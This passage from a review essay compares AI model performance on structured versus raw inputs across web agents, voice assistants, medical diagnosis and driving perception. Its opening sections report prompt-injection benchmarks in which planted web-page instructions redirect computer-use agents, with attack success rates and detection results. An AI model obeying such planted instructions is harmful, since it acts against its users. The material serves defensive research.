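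| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 42.9% | 38.7% | 96.2% | 84.4% |
| Operator (January 2025), all requests approved | 30.9% | 20.7% | – | – |
| Operator, with its safety checks | 7.6% | 8.5% | 76.8% | 60.6% |

Operator, OpenAI's web agent, stops to ask permission before risky actions. The row with all requests approved represents a user who agrees to everything.

Adding the tree lowered the attack success rate for every agent except Operator with its checks, whose rate rose by less than 1 point. Liao and colleagues suggest that agents recognize planted instructions more easily when they can also read them as text.

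The agents also became worse at their users' tasks, but two results count against the explanation that the extra input made them less capable of everything, including carrying out attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did its user's tasks almost as well as before, yet attacks on it succeeded 8 points less often. The share of cases in which an agent at least attempted the harmful goal also fell for all seven agents, including Operator with its checks.

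Performance on users' tasks fell much more for the specialized computer-use agents (10 to 16 points) than for the general models (0.5 to 4 points). Perhaps the specialized agents had learned to work from screenshots, and the additional text interfered.

Newer agents are not always safer. Liao and colleagues selected 50 cases in which attacks had been especially successful and had agents carry out each task from start to finish using screenshots. The attack succeeded in 38 of 46 completed cases with Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), compared with 25 of 50 with the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Sonnet agent often failed to reach the right page or finish the harmful task. Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) recognized the planted text in 25 of 50 cases and carried out the attack in the other 25.

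### Adding a screenshot to the tree

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, gave agents web pages as text, using accessibility trees from six copied websites, including a shop, an email service and a calendar. They counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked on a planted link or button. Across 630 cases per model, the success rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5 (August 2025) to 43% for DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) and averaged 25% over the six models tested.

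Korgul and colleagues checked their choice of format by running Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025) on the calendar site with and without a screenshot. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 cases (8.7%) with the tree alone and in 11 of 105 (10.5%) with the tree and a screenshot. The difference is not statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that the format makes no difference. A rough 95% interval for the effect of adding the screenshot runs from −6 to +10 points, so the effect could be as large as several of those in RedTeamCUA. The agent also completed only 12.5% of its users' tasks with the tree alone and 8.6% with both the tree and the screenshot, so it may have been too weak for the format to matter much. A result from one model on one site is also little evidence about other models or sites.

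Measuring the transfer gap requires attack rates for the same agent with the tree alone and with the screenshot alone, and neither study gives them. Korgul and colleagues say they tried each format separately and saw very small differences, but they give figures only for the tree alone and the tree with a screenshot. One agent in RedTeamCUA worked from trees alone, but its text-only model was specially trained to resist planted instructions, so the effect of the format cannot be separated from that of the training.

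The two studies together do not establish that an agent with only a screenshot is easier to attack than one with only a tree, which would make the transfer gap positive. That conclusion would follow if adding a tree to a screenshot made an agent safer and adding a screenshot to a tree changed nothing for the same agent. But the studies used different agents, websites, attacks and definitions of success.

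Liao and colleagues compared the formats for detectors, which only have to report whether a page contains planted instructions. On the 50 cases with especially successful attacks, GPT-4o detected the instructions in 8% of cases from trees and 30% from screenshots. GPT-4.1 (April 2025) detected them in 28% from trees and 2% from screenshots, and o4-mini in 10% from each. If agents vary in the same way, tests on trees could overestimate one model's robustness on screenshots and underestimate that of another model from the same company.

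## Assistants given typed requests and assistants given speech

Some language models accept sound as well as text, so researchers can give an assistant the same request typed or spoken. Typed text is the structured input, because its words are already separate and correct. With a recording, the assistant has to work out the words from the sound, and assistants commonly use one of two designs to do this.

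A cascade uses three separate programs. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, a language model reads the transcript and decides what to do, and a third program speaks the answer. The recogniser is the parser *h* and the transcript is its output *ŝ*. The transcript contains only words, so it omits the speaker's tone and normally doesn't show that a word was barely audible.

A direct speech model processes audio without a transcript. *ESPnet-SDS* (Arora, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the newer design and notes that most systems still used a cascade.

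The standard measure of a recogniser is its word error rate, which is the number of words it replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words the speaker said. Added words can push the rate above 100%. When Arora and colleagues ran five recognisers on recorded phone conversations, the word error rates ranged from 14.4% to 342%.

### Customer service by text and by phone

The most realistic comparison so far is *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), which turned 278 customer-service tasks from a text benchmark into simulated phone calls. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address, and a synthetic voice speaks the customer's lines. The agent has to change the company's records while following its rules. It completes the task only if the database is correct when the call ends and the customer has received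 the necessary information.

In the clean condition, customers have American accents and there is no background noise. The realistic condition adds other accents, street noise, gaps in the signal, coughs and interruptions. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, with differences calculated from the rounded scores.

| Voice agent | Clean speech | Realistic speech | Robustness drop | Level gap from GPT-5 on text (85%) | Level gap from GPT-4.1 on text (54%) |
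|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 51% | 38% | 13 | 34 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% | 14 | 36 | 5 |
| Google | 31% | 26% | 5 | 54 | 23 |

With GPT-5 as the text baseline, all three voice agents lose far more going from text to clean speech than from clean to realistic speech. But GPT-5 can reason for as long as it needs before it answers, which an agent on a live call cannot do. With GPT-4.1 as the baseline, which answers without that extra reasoning, the xAI and OpenAI agents lose 3 and 5 points going from text to clean speech, well below what they lose going from clean to realistic speech.

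Neither baseline is the text version of any of the voice agents, so these gaps in completion rate reflect differences between models as well as the effect of speech. xAI's agent completed 58% of the telecom tasks from clean speech, while GPT-4.1 completed 34% from text. Speech is hardly easier to understand than correct text, so the 24-point advantage most likely comes from differences between the models.

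A phone agent also has to decide when to speak, so it can make mistakes that have no equivalent in a typed conversation. In one of the simulated calls, the customer interrupted and the agent correctly stopped talking, but then stayed silent for five seconds. Later the customer said "Give me a moment" to somebody else in the room, and the agent replied.

Ray and colleagues also identified the first serious error in each of 91 failed calls. They looked first at tasks that two text models had completed but most voice agents had failed in clean speech. In 43 failed calls on these tasks, the first serious error was a reasoning error by the agent in 13, a transcription error by the agent in 10, and a mistake by the simulated customer in 9. Many of these calls would probably have failed even with perfect speech recognition.

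Transcription errors often occurred early. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when customers spelled them letter by letter, and without the right name an agent cannot open the account or complete any later step.

### What the realistic condition consists of

Ray and colleagues added the disturbances one at a time to the 114 retail tasks. Background noise and signal problems did the least harm overall, lowering each agent's score by 2 to 4 points. Accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points, OpenAI's by 11 and Google's by 1. Interruptions and other features of natural conversation lowered OpenAI's score by 14 points and Google's by 11, but raised xAI's by 4.

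Some of the differences between these figures are probably due to chance. xAI's agent completed 30% of the tasks when the customers' accents were the only change, but 39% when noise and interruptions were added to the accents. With 114 tasks, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 6 points, so a 9-point difference is not very surprising. Synthetic voices produced the accents, which may not resemble those of real speakers.

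Accents and street noise cannot affect typed text, so the transfer gap for them equals the drop in performance on speech. Likewise, when the cars and boxers in the Atari games changed colour, the gap equalled the drop in performance on pixels.

### The same model with text and with speech

Studies that use the same language model for typed and spoken requests give a cleaner measure of the difference in scores. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) converted written requests into synthetic speech and gave them to models that accept both text and speech. Each of the 313 requests in their main test required a function call, which is a command to another program made up of a function's name and its arguments (details such as a date or an address). The models scored 1.8 to 4.8 points lower on the spoken requests, most often because they got the value of an argument wrong.

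GPT-Realtime-1.5 had the largest of these losses, 4.8 points. It is also the model behind OpenAI's voice agent in τ-Voice, which scored 36 points below GPT-5. Although the tasks differ, the two figures suggest that the change from text to sound accounts for only part of the 36 points. But small losses can add up over a call. An agent that gets 95% of its commands right would complete only about 60% of tasks that need ten correct commands in a row.

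Cascades can lose much more accuracy. In *Spoken Function Calling* (2026), Peng, Liu and colleagues tested language models on everyday requests, first with the correct text and then with transcripts of synthetic speech. The speech recogniser, a version of OpenAI's Whisper, had a word error rate of 13.69%. The table shows the percentage of function calls that Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, got completely right.

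| Type of request | Correct text | Transcript | Level gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One command | 81.71 | 64.63 | 17.1 |
| Several commands | 81.22 | 51.27 | 30.0 |
| One command, some details missing | 37.33 | 23.77 | 13.6 |
| Several commands, some details missing | 26.04 | 16.63 | 9.4 |
| Average | 64.02 | 48.96 | 15.1 |

Qwen3-32B nearly always understood what kind of action the user wanted. It chose the right function in 93% of cases with either input. Its score for the arguments, however, fell from 84.4 to 76.0, and one wrong argument is enough to make the whole call wrong. This probably explains why requests with several commands lost the most: they contain more details that the recogniser can get wrong. (The gaps in the last two rows are smaller partly because the scores on correct text were already low.)

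### Human speech and an unchanged agent

Most of these tests use synthetic speech, which is usually clearer than a person talking. *Talk2Agent* (Chiba, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses nearly 32 hours of recordings of people reading out tasks for computer-use agents, which operate a computer on the user's behalf. GPT-5.4 had first rewritten the tasks to sound natural aloud, putting file names and symbols into words. A voice interface then transcribed each recording and passed the text to an agent that stayed the same throughout.

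An agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 61.8% of 351 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark when it received the tasks in writing. It completed between 55.4% and 58.5% when it received transcripts from four speech recognisers, and 58.9% when it received recordings of the spoken tasks directly. Speech therefore lowered the completion rate by about 3 to 6 points, depending on how the agent received it. A weaker agent, based on Qwen-3.5-9B, fell from 41.7% to 36.7% with transcripts from one of the same recognisers.

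Instructions are much longer in WildClawBench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands. A typical recording lasts almost two minutes, compared with 12 seconds for OSWorld. Chiba and colleagues used synthetic speech for this part because running the agent on every human recording would have cost too much. The agent, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored 40.8% with both the original written tasks and Gemini's transcripts, but 24.2% with transcripts from the recogniser Parakeet.

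The level gap is about 17 points with one recogniser and zero with another, although the agent and the speech were identical. When the agent directly received the rewritten, speakable text that the synthetic voice had read out, it scored 36.4%, which is lower than its score with Gemini's transcripts. Perhaps Gemini turned phrases such as "slash home slash reports" back into ordinary file paths, which the agent could use more easily. But scores varied by 2 to 4 points between repeated runs, so the difference may partly be luck.

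### One wrong number

Word error rate counts all words equally, but a task may depend on just one. *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says "Please send a package to fifteen Oak Street." A recogniser that left out "please" and "a" would make two errors in eight words, a word error rate of 25%, and the package would still arrive. A recogniser whose only error was writing "fifty" instead of "fifteen" would have a word error rate of 12.5%, but the package would go to the wrong house.

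The agent could prevent this by asking the user to confirm the number, but it can't tell from the transcript that it should ask, because fifty Oak Street is a valid address.

Some recognisers also add words that nobody said. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that when a recording breaks off mid-sentence, recognisers may complete it with a likely continuation. The paper points out that a lot could depend on the difference between "delete" and "delete all".

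Talk2Agent confirms that word error rate is a poor predictor of success on individual tasks. Across 500 combinations of task and interface, the correlation between word accuracy and task success was only 0.22. Chiba and colleagues listed the details that each task's grader depends on, such as a file name or a limit, and had a language model check which of them survived in the transcript. When they combined the results of these checks by the grader's own rules, the correlation with task success rose to 0.47.

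Recovering some of the details in a transcript may not be enough to improve the agent's score. When GPT-5.4 corrected Parakeet's transcripts, the share of task-relevant information they retained rose from 33% to 55%, but the agent's score stayed at about 22.7%. Many tasks need several details to be right at once, and the agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to speech. The same correction did raise the score, from 40.6% to 52.5%, on 15 tasks chosen because they depended heavily on terms from the user's files.

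Chiba and colleagues left safety tasks out of this analysis because an agent may score higher if the speech recogniser drops a harmful instruction that the agent should refuse.

### Making up for recognition errors

A good language model might work out what the speaker meant despite errors in the transcript. Arora and colleagues found some support for this when they replaced correct transcripts of phone conversations with a speech recogniser's output and had two small language models write the next reply. They measured the replies by perplexity, which is low when another language model can predict the text well. Perplexity hardly changed for LLaMA 3.2-1B, from 48.2 to 47.5, but rose from 113.7 to 285.1 for SmolLM v2-1.7B.

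Low perplexity is weak evidence that LLaMA coped with the errors, because a fluent confirmation that the package is on its way to fifty Oak Street would have low perplexity even if the address were wrong.

Another possible advantage of direct speech models is that they can use what users normally ask for to help interpret an unclear sound. In a cascade, the recogniser has to choose one version of the words before the language model starts work. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, using language models of the same family and size, trained on the same written examples. They tested both designs with correct text, clean speech and five levels of babble (several people talking in the background).

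The table shows the results for the larger models, which have about 7 billion parameters. At its loudest, the babble was as loud as the speaker.

| Task | Design | Correct text | Clean speech | Loudest babble | Level gap | Robustness drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-home function calls | Direct | 94.42 | 90.19 | 55.33 | 4.2 | 34.9 |
| | Cascade | 93.91 | 89.68 | 44.84 | 4.2 | 44.8 |
| Purpose of a request | Direct | 91.57 | 86.02 | 33.29 | 5.6 | 52.7 |
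| | Cascade | 91.21 | 81.97 | 26.14 | 9.2 | 55.8 |
| Names and other details | Direct | 83.17 | 65.11 | 22.39 | 18.1 | 42.7 |
| | Cascade | 83.86 | 59.84 | 20.68 | 24.0 | 39.2 |

On the function calls, both designs had a level gap of 4.2 points, but the cascade lost 10 points more under babble. Since babble cannot affect typed text, these robustness drops are also transfer gaps. A tester with only the text and clean-speech scores could not have told the two designs apart.

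One example shows how the direct model gained its advantage. When a user said "Heat down" over the babble, the recogniser transcribed it as "Feet down", and the cascade tried to switch off an object called "feet". The direct model correctly turned down the heating. When another user asked for rap music, the recogniser got every word right and the cascade responded correctly, while the direct model identified the request for music but chose rock.

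This weakness shows in the scores for names and other details. The direct model led by 5 points in clean speech but by less than 2 in the loudest babble, and with the smaller models the cascade was very slightly ahead. Choi and colleagues tested only one family of models and trained each once, so small differences are weak evidence.

Peng and colleagues found no such advantage for the direct design in speech without added noise. One model, Qwen2.5-Omni, scored about 49% with either the audio or a transcript. Among the direct models without special training for these tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o-Audio did best, with 69.0% and 68.3%, both above Qwen3-32B's score with correct text. These two may simply be stronger models, and without their scores on text we cannot tell how much speech input lowered their performance.

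The results of noise tests depend on the speech to which the noise is added. Tay and colleagues inserted short bursts of noise between phrases in recordings of real people. The average word error rate of seven recognisers rose from 4.1% to 6.7% for English sentences read aloud, and from 19.9% to 87.6% for English conversation. Tay and colleagues also report that tests with synthetic speech can seriously underestimate how often recognisers fail, so the noise results in τ-Voice, where the customer's voice is synthetic, may be too favourable.

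### Can typing errors stand in for speech?

Adding typing errors to a text benchmark takes a few lines of code, while testing with speech requires recordings, a recogniser and a lot of computation. If models that handle typing errors well also handled speech well, testers could skip the recordings.

In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) tested five language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on the same questions altered in two ways. Some versions contained typing errors, such as swapped letters or a letter from a neighbouring key. Others imitated the text a voice interface might send, either a transcript of speech, with hesitations and restarts, or a version tidied by a dictation tool. They made all the changes directly to text, so the tests did not involve a speech recogniser.

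On arithmetic and programming questions, the spoken versions lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 percentage points more than the typing errors did, but there was no clear difference on multiple-choice questions. Dictation tools that shorten what the user said caused the largest loss. They lowered accuracy by 26 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, partly because the shortening sometimes changed the question.

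Hesitations explain only some of the harm. Adding them to a clean question lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but removing them from a spoken version did not help. Hu and colleagues found that the harm depended mainly on how much of the original wording remained.

Reasoning before answering also helps more against random typing errors than against conversational phrasing. When Qwen3-8B was allowed to reason on 164 arithmetic problems, the loss from random wrong letters fell from 7.3 points to nothing measurable, while the loss from conversational phrasing fell only from 6.4 to 5.5 points. A tester who tried only typing errors on the reasoning version would have concluded that it was almost fully robust. This is one model on one small set of problems, but it is a clear reason not to use typing errors as a substitute for conversational phrasing in tests.

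Typing errors may also be a poor substitute for speech recognition errors. A typing error usually leaves a visibly wrong word, such as "fiftene", which a language model can often correct from context. A recogniser normally writes real words, so if it transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the spelling doesn't reveal the error. Most misspellings are therefore not realizable perturbations for a voice assistant, because no recording would make the recogniser produce them.

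Hu and colleagues replaced words with others that sound the same, and this had almost no effect. This is the closest their study comes to testing recognition errors, but they replaced at most three words per question and never a number. They also protected numbers from typing errors, so that the correct answer would stay the same. This makes sense for arithmetic problems, but it leaves out errors in numbers, which did the most damage in the function-calling studies.

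## Medical models given case summaries, records or patient conversations

Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors have to ask about them. Medical exam questions skip this step by including the relevant findings. A typical question might describe a 44-year-old woman with eight hours of constant pain in the upper right abdomen, nausea, a temperature of 38.5 °C and tenderness below the ribs, and ask for the most likely diagnosis (an inflamed gallbladder).

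The same woman might tell a chatbot that she has had a terrible stomach ache since last night and ask whether the prawns caused it. To turn this into an exam case, a doctor has to ask exactly where it hurts, examine her, take her temperature, leave out her guess about the prawns and put the rest into medical terms. In the notation of the first section, her illness is the state *s*, her words and test results are the raw data *o*, and the exam case is an error-free summary *ŝ*.

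In driving, a camera records everything in view whether or not the planner needs it. A patient mostly answers the questions she is asked, so a medical model has some control over its own raw input, and omitting a question can do as much harm as misunderstanding an answer.

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, give an idea of how much a complete summary helps. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, in stages on 29 written cases. The models did best at naming the final diagnosis and worst at listing the conditions that might explain the early findings, where many failed more than 80% of the time. One missing or extra condition counted as a failure, but on a more lenient measure the difference between the two tasks was still about 21 points.

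### Hospital records

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, measured the effect of making models ask for information. They used the records of 2,400 patients who had come to a Boston hospital with abdominal pain and turned out to have appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The models always started with a doctor's account of how the illness had developed. Depending on the version of the test, they either also received the physical examination, laboratory results and imaging reports all at once or had to request each of these.

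Privacy rules prohibited sending the records to commercial services, so Hager and colleagues tested Llama 2, an open model from 2023, and models derived from it. The table shows the percentage of patients diagnosed correctly.

| Model | Information supplied | Information requested | Level gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8 | 45.5 | 13.3 |
| OASST | 67.8 | 54.9 | 12.9 |
| WizardLM | 65.1 | 53.9 | 11.2 |

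The models lost some accuracy because they did not order necessary tests. OASST ordered pancreatic enzymes, a basic blood test for pancreatitis, in only 56.5% of the cases that needed it, and it correctly diagnosed 44.1% of the pancreatitis patients.

But the models did worse than doctors even when they had all the information. On a sample of 80 patients, the German junior doctors in the study averaged 87.5% and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%, while the models averaged 16 to 25 points lower than the doctors. Some of the errors were basic. Given a laboratory result and its normal range, Llama 2 Chat recognized high values about half the time and low values about a quarter of the time.

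The models were also sensitive to which information they received and in what order. Changing the order of the examination, laboratory results and imaging shifted Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. Its accuracy on the same disease rose by 21.6 points when it received only the history and laboratory results, so the score with all the information supplied was not an upper limit. A doctor could not easily have exploited this, because the best selection depended on the disease the model was supposed to identify. Hager and colleagues ran these tests only on the version with everything supplied, so the results show a lack of robustness on structured input but do not measure a transfer gap.

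Even the harder version used data that people had already processed. A doctor had questioned the patient and written up the answers. Hager and colleagues then excluded patients whose history named the diagnosis, kept only the first result of any repeated test, and removed the radiologists' conclusions, which would have revealed the diagnosis.

### Newer models on similar patients

Newer models have largely superseded these results. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) ran newer open models on the same 2,400 patients and had them gather the information themselves. Qwen-3.5 diagnosed 83.8% correctly and GLM-4.5-Air 81.2%, well above any of the Llama 2 models, which had been given all the information. On a second set of patients, covering seven diseases, Qwen-3.5 reached 90.0% and GPT-5.2 90.7%.

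*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended the second set to 546 admissions and 12 diseases. Agents based on three language models scored between 86.1% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 91.7% (Claude Sonnet 5). Four physicians had earlier correctly diagnosed 77.6% of a sample of 290 related cases, though the mix of diseases was different. The agents did worse on some diseases, such as pneumonia, where the best of the three got only 53.3% right.

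Bao and colleagues also built their own system, Decision2Care, which assigns a probability to each possible test or diagnosis instead of writing text. It scored 86.5%. Rewording its questions, reordering its options or changing the format of the record changed its accuracy by no more than about 2 points. But removing two pancreatic enzyme results lowered its accuracy on pancreatitis by 54 points, while removing the imaging reports or the routine blood tests did not affect its accuracy on that disease.

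Models can also miss findings when they read doctors' notes. Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, asked 46 models whether each of 29 conditions was present in 380 real clinical notes. The best F1 score was 72.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to that but missed about a third of the conditions that human readers had marked. Nearly all the models date from 2024 or earlier. Only one person labelled each note, under a senior radiologist's supervision, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

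### Questioning a simulated patient

Hospital records don't contain answers to questions the doctor didn't ask, so to test a model's own questions, researchers usually have a second language model play the patient. Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentClinic* with 215 cases from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions. The model being tested can question the patient and order examinations, and a third model supplies the results. After at most 20 exchanges, the tested model has to name the disease, and a fourth model checks the answer.

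Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in 62.1% of cases, GPT-4 in 51.6% and Llama 3 70B in 19%. These are old models, although the paper appeared in April 2026. Three physicians averaged 54%, but their scores varied so much that the average is a poor estimate for physicians in general. A model's score on the written MedQA questions only weakly predicted its score in conversation, and some models were less than a tenth as accurate in conversation as on the written questions.

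Part of that fall comes from a change in answer format, because the written questions list possible answers and AgentClinic requires the model to name the disease unaided. A model with only partial knowledge of the right disease can pick it from a list but may fail to name it without one.

Schmidgall and colleagues measured the missing information more directly. In a sample of GPT-4's conversations, the model obtained 67% of the relevant facts in the written case overall, 72% when its diagnosis was correct and 63% when it was wrong. That difference is fairly small, so missing facts probably explain only some of the errors, or else a few facts matter much more than the others, as the enzymes did for Decision2Care.

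When Schmidgall and colleagues cut the conversation limit from 20 exchanges to 10, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 25%, partly because it sometimes ran out of turns before giving a diagnosis. Raising the limit to 30 also lowered its accuracy, to 43%, perhaps because a longer conversation is harder for the model to use. GPT-4's accuracy as the doctor was also 4 to 6 points lower when GPT-3.5 or Mixtral played the patient instead of GPT-4. As the patient, GPT-3.5 tended to repeat the doctor's question in its answer, while GPT-4 volunteered new details.

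Models still trailed people in a more recent simulation of psychiatry, a field that depends heavily on interviewing. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with 14 medical trainees and 8 experts. On objective measures of competence, the strongest model built specifically for medicine scored on average 27 points below the trainees and 37 below the experts. But graders rated the best models above the experts for rigour of diagnosis and suitability of treatment, though not for interviewing.

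### A patient who has already decided

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, also turned MedQA questions into conversations, but got what looks like the opposite result. They tested six models from OpenAI and Google on all 1,273 cases in the test set. Each model talked to a patient played by GPT-4o-Mini for three rounds, then chose one of the four original answers. Each model's accuracy was within 6 points of its accuracy on the written questions.

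Zuo and colleagues then had the patient believe the most misleading of the three wrong answers. The patient insisted on it throughout and stressed whatever seemed to support it. The patient still mentioned the facts that contradicted it, but with less emphasis. The last column of the table shows the results when o1-mini, a model designed to reason before answering, read the finished conversation and made the diagnosis instead.

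| Model talking to the patient | Unbiased patient | Biased patient | Robustness drop | Biased patient, o1-mini diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 | 67.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 | 65.8% |
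| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% | 2.1 | – |

The biased and unbiased conversations had the same number of rounds, drew on the same facts and ended with the same four options. Only the patient's account changed, so the dialogue format cannot explain the drop. The errors also suggest that the patient's account caused it. If a model chose at random among the wrong answers, a third of its errors would match the patient's belief. The actual share ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

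Zuo and colleagues' patient in effect gave the model the exam question, opening with a detailed account that included test results and phrases such as "a bulging disc impinging on a lumbar spinal nerve". The model hardly had to ask anything, so the result doesn't show that conversation itself has almost no effect on accuracy. In AgentClinic, where the model had to draw the facts out, accuracy was often much lower. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* likewise reports a fall in accuracy when neurosurgery exam cases became conversations. All three results fit the idea that a model's accuracy depends on what the patient tells it, whether the problem is a missing fact or a misleading emphasis.

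GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the biased patient, but o1-mini got 63.7% right from conversations that GPT-3.5 Turbo had conducted (last column of the table). Those conversations therefore contained much of the necessary information, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had failed to use it. Telling the models to watch for bias helped far less, and sometimes did harm.

But the patient's belief had harmed the conversations as well as the final decisions. When o1-mini talked to the biased patient itself, it scored 85.1%, 10 to 21 points more than when it worked from the other models' conversations. With an unbiased patient, the difference was only 2 to 9 points. Perhaps the weaker models had agreed with the patient during the conversations, and o1-mini then treated their agreement as evidence.

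Schmidgall and colleagues had also tried biased patients and biased doctors, with much milder results. GPT-4 lost at most 4 points, which they contrast with a loss of up to 10.2 points in earlier work that added a biasing sentence to written exam questions. The disturbances in the two tests hardly match. GPT-4 sometimes refused to act out its assigned bias, as it did in 25 of 215 conversations about gender bias, so the conversational test was probably weaker. The transfer gap of about −6 points therefore may not mean that GPT-4 is more robust in conversation than on written questions.

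### Members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, replaced the simulated patient with real people. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in 2024 and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants imagined that the symptoms were theirs, decided what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind that choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

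When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right care in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. Participants without a language model chose care about as well as those using one, and were better at naming conditions.

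The conversations show where the 60 points were lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of them, or about 69% on average, so roughly 26 points were lost because the models had worse information than the full scenario, or made worse use of it. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important details, and more symptoms came up later in only 7 of those 16. Small differences in wording could also matter. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

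The other 34 points or more were lost after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were correct, so they picked out the correct suggestions barely better than chance. In the earlier comparisons, such as those of planners that control the brakes directly, the output doesn't depend on a person who may misunderstand or ignore it.

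The gap might be smaller for newer models, since the three tested are now old. It might also be smaller for people who are really ill, who may describe their pain more fully than someone acting out a scenario. Participants typed their messages, so the results don't include errors from speech recognition. The scoring may favour the models, since an answer counted as correct if any listed condition was relevant, and a longer list is more likely to include one.

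### Simulated patients compared with real ones

Trials with real people are slow and expensive. Bean and colleagues tested whether simulated patients would give the same results by having GPT-4o play the participants, with the same scenarios, questions and assistants. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, at least 26 percentage points more than the real participants, and chose the right care in 57.3%, at least 13 points more.

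If the simulated scores were too high by a constant amount, testers could subtract it and still see which scenarios cause trouble. To check whether the overestimate was constant, Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating the real users' score on each scenario to the simulated users' score. A slope of 1 would mean that the two scores rise and fall by the same amount, and a slope of 0 that the simulated score does not help predict the real one. For the choice of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. With only ten scenarios per model, the uncertainty is large, but the upper ends of the intervals are all below 0.65.

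The simulated users were also too similar. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care. Real people given the same scenario differ in what they notice and mention, and in how much they trust the answer. One participant in the trial deliberately held back a symptom to test the model's suggestions, which a simulated patient following its instructions would be unlikely to do. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* that it is unclear how closely simulated responses reflect those of real patients.

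The losses of 7 to 39 points with a biased patient are hard to apply to real consultations. Zuo and colleagues think they may have overestimated the usual effect, because few real patients hold on to one wrong diagnosis so firmly throughout. But they may also have underestimated it, because their simulated patient gave the evidence against the belief in precise medical language, while a real patient convinced that prawns had made her ill might never mention the pain under her ribs. Bean and colleagues did not vary what their participants believed, so their trial measured a gap in overall performance with real users, but not a drop caused by bias that could be compared with the simulated one.

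## Simulating the errors of a perception system

Simulated patients were a poor guide to how real people use a medical chatbot. Driving researchers also use a stand-in, called a perception error model, which replaces the perception system and adds a real system's typical mistakes to the true object list. They can check the model by running the real detector on the same scenes. Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* that the British company Five tried this approach as a compromise between simulating every sensor in detail and testing only with correct objects.

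### Building an error model

Most error models come from the same four steps:

1. Run a real detector on recorded sensor data that already has labels for the true position of every road user.
2. Match each detected object to a labelled one. A labelled object with no match is a miss, and a detection with no match is a false object.
3. Fit a model of these errors: how likely the detector is to miss an object, how far off its positions are and, in some versions, where it reports objects that don't exist.
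4. In the simulator, give the model the true object list, draw a random set of errors and pass the resulting list to the planner.

The recordings in the first step should be ones the detector was not trained on. The forecasting studies showed that perception programs make fewer errors on their training data, so an error model fitted to that data would underestimate the errors on new recordings.

Piazzoni and colleagues call the true objects *W* and the perceived ones *W̃*, and define a perception error model (PEM) as an approximation of the whole sensing and perception system (S&P):

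PEM(*W*) ≈ S&P(*W*) = *W̃* = *W* + *E*

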